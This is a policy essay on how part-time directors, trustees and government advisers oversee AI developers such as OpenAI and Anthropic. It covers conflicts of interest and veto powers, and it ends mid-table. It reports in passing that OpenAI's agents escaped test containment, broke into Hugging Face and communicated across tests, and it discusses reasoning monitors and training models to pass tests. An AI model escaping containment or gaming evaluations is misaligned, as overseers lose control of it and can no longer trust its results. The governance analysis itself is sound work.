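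Better reporting lines won't help directors learn of incidents that nobody at the company has noticed. In October OpenAI disclosed two more incidents that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Directors therefore need to ask how much of the agents' activity the company monitors, as well as what the monitoring has found. OpenAI's systems for checking models' written reasoning did not run on the July tests. The company later estimated that a newer version of these systems would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

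OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and is writing clearer rules on who can stop a test. It could add a rule for directors, such as requiring staff to call the committee's chair within 24 hours whenever an agent gets past a barrier meant to contain it, even if nobody seems to have been harmed. Some calls would be false alarms, but a short call takes little of a part-time director's time.

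### Do outside directors help when information is hard to get?

The best evidence comes from *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010). Like the later studies of busy directors, it relied on a change imposed from outside the companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and related stock exchange rules forced some American companies to add outside directors, and companies that already met the requirements served as a comparison.

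Duchin and colleagues also estimated how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, from how many financial analysts followed it, how much their profit forecasts differed, and how wrong the forecasts turned out to be. Adding outside directors improved performance at companies where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get, so an average across both groups would hide these effects.

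Outside directors can do harm because they help make decisions as well as give advice. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, an earlier draft by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, suggests that poorly informed directors may push a company down unprofitable paths. In another working version, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2008) found that companies choose their boards as if they knew that outsiders are less useful where information is hard to get.

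Facts about model safety are very hard to learn because they are technical and often secret, and they can change with each new model. A poorly informed safety committee might insist on a familiar but useless test, or reassure the public about a system it doesn't understand. It could also delay a safe model while overlooking a dangerous one that the company uses only internally.

However, the study measured financial performance, not safety, and its measure of information costs fits safety badly. Alphabet counts as easy to understand by that measure because many analysts follow it, but they forecast profits, not whether an agent will try to escape from a test. A director could therefore be well informed about Alphabet's revenue and know very little about Gemini's failures.

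Removing the outsiders would leave executives to judge their own work, so developers should try to make safety information easier for the outsiders to understand. One way is to appoint people who need less explanation, such as Kolter and Christiano. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that after Altman's return she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than those they had replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice.

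Staff can also help part-time directors. The 2025 agreements with the state attorneys general require the Group to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any employees dedicated to overseeing the Group, although it had hired people for its grant-making.

Outside testers could help directors judge safety in some of the ways analysts help them judge finances. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, and they published their own report on the agents' behavior. This gave the directors a second account to compare with management's. Such an account would be more independent if the committee chose the testers and received their findings directly.

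### An internal audit team for safety

Internal auditors are common at banks and other large companies. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so that the managers they examine can't easily suppress the results. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic and Alphabet are listed, does not.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that leading developers set up an internal audit team for risks from their models. The team could find weak risk management, give the board more accurate information about the risks and take reports from whistleblowers. At OpenAI, for example, auditors could have asked early in 2026 what staff should do, and whom they had to tell, if agents in separate tests began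 to communicate. They might have discovered the lack of a rule before staff needed one.

The EU's code of practice already contains much of this idea. Developers that have signed its safety chapter agree to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another independent body, that their risk management is adequate. An internal audit team or equivalent should support that person.

Schuett also described the proposal's limits. Audits create extra work and slow people down. Senior managers can capture the auditors by influencing their budgets, bonuses or next jobs. The benefits also depend on having auditors who can recognize a bad practice, and the few people who can do that for advanced AI could probably earn more by building it.

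Audits are also periodic, while a safety incident may last only days. An auditor who checked test environments every spring would have noticed the message board in May only by lucky timing. Auditors are most useful for testing the alarms in advance, and on-call staff still have to respond when one goes off.

### What may a director tell the investor or body that appointed them?

Directors' duty of loyalty requires them to keep a company's confidential information secret, even without a separate agreement. After they leave, the duty still covers what they learned as directors. Observers and advisers normally have a contractual duty of secrecy. These rules exist partly to stop leaks between rival companies, but they also limit what directors may tell the investor or body that put them on the board.

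Delaware lets directors share some company information with shareholders. A 2024 Court of Chancery case, *Icahn Partners v. deSouza*, concerned a director of the gene-sequencing company Illumina who worked for the investor Carl Icahn and had given Icahn's firm some of Illumina's legal advice. The court said a shareholder may see such material if it used a contract or its own voting power to put the director on the board. Sharing may also be proper if the director controls the shareholder or owes it a fiduciary duty. Neither exception applied to Icahn's firm, which had nominated the director but needed other shareholders' votes to elect him, so the court removed the privileged information from the firm's lawsuit.

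By this reasoning, Anthropic's trustees could probably see the same information as the directors they elect, because the trust fills those seats with its own votes. They need some of that information to judge whether a director is doing the job well. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's directors are also the Group's directors, so they have both boards' information. Under English law, which is stricter by default, a director generally needs the company's consent before passing confidential information to the shareholder that appointed them.

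The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD also bars a listed company's directors from giving important unpublished information on its behalf to selected investors, unless the recipients have agreed to keep it confidential. Suppose a venture capitalist on a developer's board learns that a safety problem will delay the developer's main model by six months. If the venture firm heard this and sold its shares before the announcement, it could be liable for insider trading. Some investors therefore stop trading in a company while one of their partners is on its board.

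### When may the board withhold papers from a director?

Boards can keep papers from a director with a conflict of interest, but they can't quietly treat an inconvenient colleague as an outsider. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery listed three ways to limit a director's access to the company's legal advice:

- The director agreed to the limit in advance.
- The board openly formed a special committee with its own lawyers.
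- The director and the company had become clear opponents, so that the director could no longer reasonably expect to share the company's lawyers.

In practice, most directors agree not to see papers about their own conflicts. The company secretary can black out a rival supplier's price and leave the rest of a paper readable. The director should know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, because directors can't challenge an omission they don't know about. Someone without a conflict should decide what to withhold. A chief executive who decides alone can use a conflict of interest as an excuse to keep a critic uninformed.

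### Can directors speak publicly about safety?

No general rule stops a director from discussing AI safety in public, as long as they don't reveal confidential information or act against the company's interests. But many companies ask directors to leave public statements to the chair or chief executive, and a director who criticizes the company may lose colleagues' trust.

A director's published work can cause conflict even when it discloses nothing confidential. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, an academic paper that used public information and compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. Altman complained that criticism from a director could damage OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating. Toner has since alleged that he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

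Christiano (2026) published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the day OpenAI's Foundation announced his appointment. He put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular". He relied on public evidence, and people at OpenAI knew his opinion before he saw any confidential papers. If something he reads as a director later makes him more worried, he will find it much harder to explain why.

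Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality, according to Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter*. In Musk's lawsuit, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. A court can compel such answers, but the public should not have to wait for a lawsuit to get them. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the committee's requests and delays without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

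A director who believes a company is hiding a danger has limited legal protection. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect certain employees who work on serious safety risks, so they don't cover outside directors, who aren't employees. Federal rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This would cover a report that a listed developer misled investors about a safety failure, but not reports about every dangerous decision.

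Resigning can also make a disagreement public. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company must describe the disagreement in a public filing within four business days. If the director has written a letter about the circumstances, the company must file that too. Directors of Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet could use this rule to put a safety objection on record. OpenAI's directors can't yet, because neither of its organizations is listed.

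## Can government officials and advisers hold these roles?

US law allows a government official to sit on an AI developer's board, but it is a crime for that official to work on government matters that directly affect the developer's finances, unless the government grants a waiver or an exemption applies. Former officials can join a developer as soon as they leave office, though for a time they cannot lobby their old department. Some people have left one position before taking the other, as Paul Christiano did in 2024. In September 2026, however, he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while still advising the government.

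### Did Christiano's government job continue?

Christiano led research on aligning AI with human interests at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named him to the leadership of its AI Safety Institute (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Reports differ on whether he still worked at the center when he joined the board. The OpenAI Foundation described him in the present tense as a senior adviser there, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to the job in the past tense. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left the center but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. According to *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors*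 (2026), a TechCrunch article republished by Ammon News, he would keep advising the government.

The Foundation's version is the most likely to be right, because it came with a promise of recusal that would have been pointless if he had left the government. Axios also described him as a full member of both OpenAI boards, although he is only an observer at OpenAI Group. But the Foundation's announcement dates from September, so it does not show whether he still had the government job in December. None of these accounts gives his working hours.

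The recusal covers anything related to OpenAI and, with good reason, evaluations of rivals' models. If Christiano helped test an unreleased version of Claude, he would learn about a competitor's product while serving on OpenAI's safety committee. A harsh report on Claude could also help OpenAI win customers.

### The criminal ban on conflicts of interest

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bans officials in the executive branch from taking part "personally and substantially" in a government matter that would affect certain financial interests. According to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary of the law for officials, these include the interests of:

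- the official, and the official's spouse and minor children;
- the official's general partner in a business;
- an organization in which the official is a director, trustee, officer, general partner or employee;
- anyone with whom the official is negotiating, or has arranged, a future job.

An official can break this law without gaining any money. For example, someone who works at a federal health agency and is also an unpaid trustee of a hospital may not advise the agency on a grant to that hospital. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 208*, giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part, so leaving the final decision to a colleague does not avoid a violation.

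The ban covers Christiano because he sits on the Foundation's board, even though the Foundation is a charity. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion at the 2025 restructuring, so a government decision that hurt the Group would usually hurt the Foundation too. Christiano has no OpenAI equity of his own to add to the conflict, and had none when he joined the government, according to what he wrote in the comments under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the LessWrong version of his announcement.

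The ban applies only when the effect on the financial interest is direct and predictable, and the matter concerns particular companies or people, or a small and identifiable group of them. An adviser can therefore advise on a policy for the whole economy, but probably not on a rule that only a handful of AI developers must follow. The table applies these conditions to work that an adviser in Christiano's position might do.

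| Government task | Does the announced recusal cover it? | Does section 208 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing an OpenAI model** | Yes | Yes |
| **Testing a Claude model** | Yes | Only if the results would directly affect OpenAI's finances |
| **Advising on a safety rule for the largest developers** | Probably, since OpenAI is one of them | Probably |
| **Research on how to detect deception by AI models** | Probably not | Probably not |
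| **Advising on immigration rules for all scientists** | No | No |

The third task in the table, which concerns a safety rule for the largest developers, is the most important. An adviser with his knowledge could do the most good there, but one with a loyalty to OpenAI could also do the most harm.

Another federal law generally bars regular government employees from representing a company before a federal agency, so Christiano could not speak for OpenAI in a meeting with his colleagues at the Commerce Department. The restriction is narrower for part-time officials.

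### Waivers and part-time officials

An agency can waive the ban for a particular official if the official first discloses the interest in full and the person who appointed them then decides in writing that it is not large enough to affect the official's work. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), an official without a waiver or an exemption must recuse themselves. A waiver to test OpenAI's models would be hard to justify for one of the Foundation's directors, given the size of the Foundation's stake. A narrower waiver, for rules that affect every large developer alike, would be easier to defend.

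Section 208 expressly covers "special government employees", whom the government takes on for temporary duties on no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Most outside experts on federal advisory boards are in this category. Richard Fontaine, now a trustee at Anthropic, spent four years on one such board, the Defense Policy Board.

The law is more lenient with these experts because the government often wants them for the knowledge they gain in their main job. If they sit on a formal advisory committee, the agency can grant a waiver when its need for them outweighs the potential conflict. They may also advise on general rules that affect their outside employer, as long as the rules affect that employer no differently from the rest of its industry.

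Reserve officers also count as special government employees while on active duty for training. Suppose the head of products at an AI developer is an Army reserve officer who trains for three weeks a year. The officer could teach soldiers how language models make mistakes, but could not help the Army choose between the developer's model and a rival's. Writing the Army's technical requirements for AI software would be a harder case. If only four companies could meet them, the requirements would directly affect the officer's employer, and the exemption for advisory committees would not apply.

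Prosecutors rarely use section 208. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a research group that tracks federal law enforcement, reports two prosecutions under the section in fiscal year 2026, in a government with about two million civilian employees. The low number may partly reflect officials' compliance, since a willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. In practice, agency ethics lawyers guide officials much more than prosecutors do.

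### What the government gives up

The recusal takes Christiano away from the work he knew best. At the center he had evaluated advanced models, including their abilities that matter for national security, and Financial News reported that he designed and ran tests of the leading companies' models. He can still contribute to research and some kinds of standards, but the people testing the next model can't ask him to help interpret unexpected results.

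A large agency could replace him more easily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a center with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had lost staff, stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

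The center has had trouble keeping a director, too. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished the hiring process (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November, the head of the center's parent institute was doing the job in addition to his own.

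Christiano could have avoided the conflict by resigning from the government, but the government would then have lost all of his help instead of part of it. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how much time he spends there and whether someone else has taken over the evaluations. If he works a few hours a week on research, the government keeps some scarce expertise and gives up little. If he holds one of the center's few senior technical posts, the government would do better to give it to someone who can test models.

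### Leaving one position first

Anthropic named the five original members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, and two of them had left by the following April because of work connected with government. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, left in December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April when he joined the US AI Safety Institute.

The law may not have required either of them to leave. Section 208 did not cover Matheny's work at RAND, which gets most of its funding from federal agencies but is not part of the government. The section does mention trustees, but the trust's shares in Anthropic have no economic value, so a lawyer could have argued that the trust had no financial interest that a government decision could affect.

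Both had sensible reasons to leave anyway. If RAND's chief executive had also helped to choose Anthropic's directors, readers could reasonably have questioned the independence of a RAND report on regulating AI. Christiano's job in 2024 was to lead the institute's work on AI safety, and he could hardly have done that while recused from testing Anthropic's models. This probably explains why he left the trust in 2024 but could keep both positions in 2026, since an adviser can be recused from evaluations more easily than the person in charge of them.

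Leaving a role does not immediately end a conflict of interest. Under federal impartiality rules, officials should generally stay out of specific matters involving an organization they served within the past year, unless their agency decides otherwise. Christiano may therefore have needed permission to work on Anthropic's models during his first year at the institute.

With these exits, the trust lost its best-known expert on AI alignment and the head of a leading security research organization within five months, and by the end of May 2024 it had not replaced either of them. It later accepted an overlap similar to the one Matheny had avoided. Fontaine joined in 2025 and still runs a think tank that publishes work on AI policy. RAND depends more on federal money, which might justify treating the two cases differently, but people in these positions seem to be deciding for themselves how much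 overlap is too much.

### Former officials

Federal law lets former officials take a job at a developer but limits what they can do there. They may never represent the company before the government on a specific contract or case in which they took a substantial part as officials. Former senior officials also may not try to influence their old department on anyone's behalf for at least a year. They can still advise the company privately from their first day.

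Dan Driscoll became an adviser at OpenAI in November 2026, two months after resigning as Secretary of the Army. *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (Carter, 2026) reported that the job was newly created. According to OpenAI, Driscoll will advise on how AI can strengthen national security, with a focus on US allies, and help its staff understand what security institutions need. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said the move could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) covered the hire as part of OpenAI's growing interest in defense.

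If the Army had been choosing an AI supplier while Driscoll ran it, and he had taken part in the decision, he could never speak to the Army about that contract on OpenAI's behalf. He could, however, tell OpenAI's sales staff in general terms what Army commanders worry about when they buy software, as long as he didn't reveal confidential information. The lobbying rules don't cover this advice, though it may be more valuable to a developer than a phone call to a former colleague.

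Section 208 also covers future jobs. If an official starts negotiating for a job with a developer before resigning, the law immediately bars that official from matters affecting the developer. Nothing suggests that Driscoll broke this rule. But it doesn't cover an official who merely hopes for an offer, and who could treat a company leniently for years before any talks begin.

Paul Nakasone also left the government before joining OpenAI's board. He stepped down as head of the National Security Agency in early 2024 and became a director that June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. A director's job involves less contact with government customers than Driscoll's, so the lobbying limits probably restricted him less.

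In the UK, former ministers should seek official advice before taking a new job within two years of leaving office. The usual conditions forbid them to lobby the government during that period or to use privileged information from their time as ministers, but these conditions are not legally binding. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak now advises Anthropic, according to Financial News. He left office in July 2024, so the two years ended in July 2026. Matt Clifford stepped down in September 2026 as chair of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, and joined Anthropic.

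### Does government experience make oversight better?

An overseer who has tested AI models for the government is likely to ask better questions than a banker or a retired executive. Christiano knows which tests a careful outsider would run and how a developer might make weak results look reassuring. Few people have this experience, and most of them have worked for a developer. A strict ban on holding both roles would force many of them to choose between the two, and the government would often lose them because it can't match developers' pay.

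The main worry is that regulators will become too friendly with the companies they regulate. TechCrunch wrote that Christiano's recusal "will hardly quell" concerns about the industry's influence on policy. Financial News mentioned his appointment alongside those of other recruits from government, including Dean Ball, who helped to draft President Trump's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026. These moves don't show that anyone was lenient in office, but current officials can see from them that developers hire people like them, and may therefore avoid making enemies at a future employer.

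Section 208 concerns financial interests, so it doesn't cover friendships. According to Financial News, Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. A friendship like that could sway an official as much as a small shareholding, but the impartiality rules deal with it only loosely.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Matheny's time in the White House in 2021 and 2022. It reported that staff he brought in later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, and that he and they had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Some people called this a conflict of interest. The connection is indirect, and Matheny became an Anthropic trustee only after leaving the White House. People who share a funder may support the same policy because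 they agree with it. But the case shows how much influence could pass through networks that financial disclosure forms barely describe.

An official's past agreement with an AI developer can also matter. Christiano confirmed in the LessWrong comments that when he left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He joined the AI Safety Institute in April 2024, a month before OpenAI released most former employees from that promise. He had not discussed the promise publicly until commenters asked about it, and one of them found his explanation reasonable. The government should want to know about any such promise before it asks someone to judge the company's models.

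Privileged access is a more practical risk. Someone who has designed government tests knows roughly what they measure, and a developer with that knowledge could train a model to pass them without making it safer. Recusal stops Christiano from learning about new tests, but he still remembers the old ones. Federal law bars officials from disclosing companies' trade secrets or using nonpublic information for private gain. These rules work well for documents but less well for a general sense of what the testers care about. The center could protect itself by changing its tests after an evaluator joins a developer.

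Christiano's public statements since joining the board are some evidence that OpenAI has not captured him. In a November podcast interview, he called on developers to pause work on better training algorithms until they can protect that work from theft. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A director trying to please the company would probably not have said this. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

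He probably could not give the same advice to the government. A pause in this research would directly affect OpenAI's finances, and section 208 applies whether an official's advice would help or hurt the outside organization. The rule therefore excludes a critic of the industry from the discussion just as it would a lobbyist. That is a loss, but an agency can't easily exempt advisers who disagree with their own companies, because it would have to judge whether the disagreement was sincere.

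Some AI safety researchers think he should not have joined OpenAI. Partly in response, one commenter on LessWrong resigned from Constellation, a research center popular in the field. The commenter argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety movement, and that working with OpenAI had led researchers, including the commenter, to behave with less integrity. Another commenter replied that some people should join powerful institutions and argue from the inside, even though they will speak less freely, while others stay independent. The second view is more persuasive as long as enough capable people stay independent, and the government's testing center is one of the places that most needs them.

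The Commerce Department could address several of these concerns by publishing Christiano's recusal in full, along with his hours and the name of whoever now does the work he gave up. Anyone can get a copy of a section 208 waiver by asking for it. No equivalent rule covers recusals, so the public knows about this one mainly from a footnote in an announcement by OpenAI's foundation.

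## Can part-time overseers stop a decision, and who holds them to account?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up entirely of part-time directors, has the legal power to stop the release of a model. Anthropic's trustees lack that power, but they can replace most of the company's directors, who have it. The public knows of only two times such a power was formally used against a release. Both times, OpenAI's committee asked for a delay, and no public account explains when or why. Outsiders have few ways to remove these overseers or take them to court.

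### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes and in October 2025 accepted a new plan in return for about 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result substantially better than the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

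The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives most of the detail on the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI Group. The Foundation holds special Class N shares in the Group. While it keeps them, only its board can appoint the Group's directors, and the board can also remove them. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry votes on directors. A stock-market listing would therefore not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation's board could agree to give up its right to appoint directors, but would first have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice.

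The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and has unusually strong powers for a board committee:

- It oversees the safety and security practices that the whole organization follows when it develops and deploys models.
- A contract between the Foundation and the Group gives it "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

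The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. He receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, plus any extra safety information they get. But if managers don't tell the directors about a warning, the memorandum does not entitle Kolter to it either.

The Foundation can also demand staff and other resources from the Group without paying for them. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation still has no staff of its own for overseeing the Group, its directors can use this power to get some.

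Both states wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the Group's board. Paul Christiano became the second in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. California's version calls for a "current" director to take this role. Read literally, that means someone who was already on the board in October 2025. Christiano was not, but his appointment serves the same purpose.

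### How Anthropic's trust gets and keeps its power

Early on, according to The Information, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled one of five board seats and would eventually control three. It now elects four of seven directors.

The trust's lawyers, writing on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. Its purpose matches Anthropic's. The company's founders helped select the first trustees, who have since chosen their own successors. Customers, employees and the public don't vote on who becomes a trustee.

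Before the listing, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. The trust could then ask its directors to oppose the transfer.

In 2023 the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article gave three ways to change the trust's powers:

1. The trustees and the shareholders agree to the change.
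2. The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only before the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of shareholders (a proportion well above half) approves it, with or without the trustees' consent.

The trustees can now elect a majority of the board, so under those terms the directors can no longer approve a change without the shareholders. The lawyers called the supermajority vote a "failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time because the lawyers expected a firm commitment to become more necessary as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

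### Following one risky model through both companies

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can find unknown flaws in banks' software. Managers believe their safeguards will stop criminals from using it and want to release it in two weeks. One part-time overseer reads the test results and thinks the managers are wrong.

The table shows who does what. Anthropic's column is based partly on the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

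| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessing the risk** | An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards | Staff test the model and report on its abilities and safeguards |
| **Deciding on release** | The chief executive, or someone designated to decide instead | The chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Informing part-timers** | Managers brief the Safety and Security Committee on major releases | The board and the trust learn of important risk decisions before the company acts on them |
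| **Stopping the release directly** | The committee can halt it | A majority of the board can order managers to wait |
| **Stopping it indirectly** | The Foundation can replace the Group's directors | The trust can replace up to four directors |

At OpenAI, an overseer who is worried about a model needs to persuade the rest of a small committee. The committee can order a halt on the day of the briefing, without showing that the model has crossed one of the company's thresholds.

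A worried trustee at Anthropic has much more to do, and must persuade the other trustees and then the directors whom the trust elected. If all four of the trust's board seats are filled and those directors agree, they can outvote the other three. If they refuse, the trust can replace them, but it must first find people who are willing to serve and able to understand the problem. One of its board seats stayed empty from May until at least October 2026. In this example, the model would probably be on sale before the new directors had begun their work.

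The board might also learn of the release too late. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen an explicit rule at Anthropic requiring such decisions to go to the board. Delaware law gives a board final authority over the company's business, so the directors can intervene without such a rule, but a rule would make managers wait for them.

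Boards can also dismiss the chief executive. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, the charity expert who testified for Elon Musk, said a nonprofit's board may properly do this if the chief executive is not advancing its mission. But dismissal is a poor way to settle a dispute about one model, because it puts the whole company in turmoil when a two-week delay might resolve the dispute.

SpaceX and Alphabet have no comparable outside body. Their directors could vote to stop a release, but Musk at SpaceX, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, have enough votes to replace them.

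A power to halt releases also cannot prevent harm that models cause before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it could presumably have required stricter controls on the tests, but only if it had known about the earlier escapes.

### Has anyone used these powers?

Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter, who told the court about the Safety and Security Committee's two requests for a delay, also said the committee had met no pushback. That could mean managers take the committee seriously and know it could turn a request into an order. It could also mean the committee asks only for delays that managers can easily accept. Two short delays to unimportant models would be much weaker evidence of the committee's power than one long delay to a model that OpenAI badly wanted to sell.

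OpenAI announced several larger delays later in the year, but it presented them as management's decisions:

- On August 7 it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to develop and release, therefore required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).
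- Later that month it said that it had paused training for two weeks and added security controls. The controls increased the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).
- On September 28 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026)).

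The committee may have influenced all three decisions in private. The decisions show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes accept a costly delay. But part-time overseers matter most when managers want to go ahead, and nobody has described the committee stopping a release that managers were determined to make.

Anthropic's trust has used its power to appoint directors, but no public account describes it removing one, or the directors it appointed blocking a release. OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the only well-known case of outside directors openly overruling the head of a leading AI developer, and he was reinstated within days.

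### Is Anthropic's trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, argued that outsiders could not tell whether the trust had the power to constrain the company. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and a shareholder supermajority of unknown size could rewrite it without the trustees' consent. A few large investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to do so.

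On October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, still described the trust as opaque. The article said the trust could block important decisions, but under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

Later developments have addressed part of Stein-Perlman's argument. The trust can now elect most of the board. Large investors are also less of a threat than they seemed in 2024, because Anthropic's business partners mainly hold non-voting shares and outside investors cannot win an ordinary shareholder vote without the founders' support.

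Anthropic's founders and employees are now the people best placed to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that they can do so together. Class E stock, which Anthropic created for employees other than the co-founders, has no economic value and carries votes only on certain matters.

The founders cannot abolish the trust after an argument without the employees' support, which is a real check on their power. Many employees joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and they might side with the trustees. But this check could fail to protect the trust when it matters most. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. If Anthropic's trust tried to force out a popular chief executive, employees could also side with the executive in a vote, particularly if a delayed model had lowered the value of their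 shares.

The trust therefore has some power, but much more against investors than against a united company. It can choose directors who will ask difficult questions and support a safety team that disagrees with other managers. Supporters quoted by TNW (2026) say that a well-known trustee such as Ben Bernanke makes the trust more embarrassing to ignore. That might discourage the founders from overruling the trustees in public, though it would matter less if the disagreement stayed private.

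### Do the trustees know enough about AI safety?

Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but the four trustees in office in late October had built their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics.

Governance experience suits the trust's main job, choosing directors. Bernanke has run a large institution under intense pressure and can probably recognize a director who will stand up to a chief executive. Anthropic also employs many safety researchers whom the trustees can consult. Five alignment researchers as trustees might be worse at choosing directors, and most of them would have friends or former colleagues at the company.

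This defense would be stronger if the directors had the knowledge that the trustees lack. But in October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of a drug company's chief executive and a former finance chief. The trustees and the directors they choose therefore both rely on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical evidence. If the staff disagree, the directors may be unable to tell who is right.

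One or two experts would make a large difference. At a committee meeting, someone who has tested models can point out a missing experiment, and the other members can then use their experience to insist on an answer. In late October, the board and the trustees each had a vacancy, so the trust could have added this knowledge without asking anyone to leave.

Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. The structure gives outsiders little protection if the trustees are timid or badly informed.

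### Do overlapping boards weaken OpenAI's oversight?

Ellen Aprill worries that potential profits may sway directors who serve both the charity and the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) raised a similar concern when the agreement became public. CalMatters asked OpenAI for details of any safeguards for the Foundation's independence and got no reply.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also make up the Group's board. Suppose the Group's board approves a plan that Kolter and Christiano oppose, and each shared director votes the same way on both boards. The table shows whether the Foundation's full board would reverse the decision.

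| Group vote, for and against | Foundation vote, for and against | Would the Foundation reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
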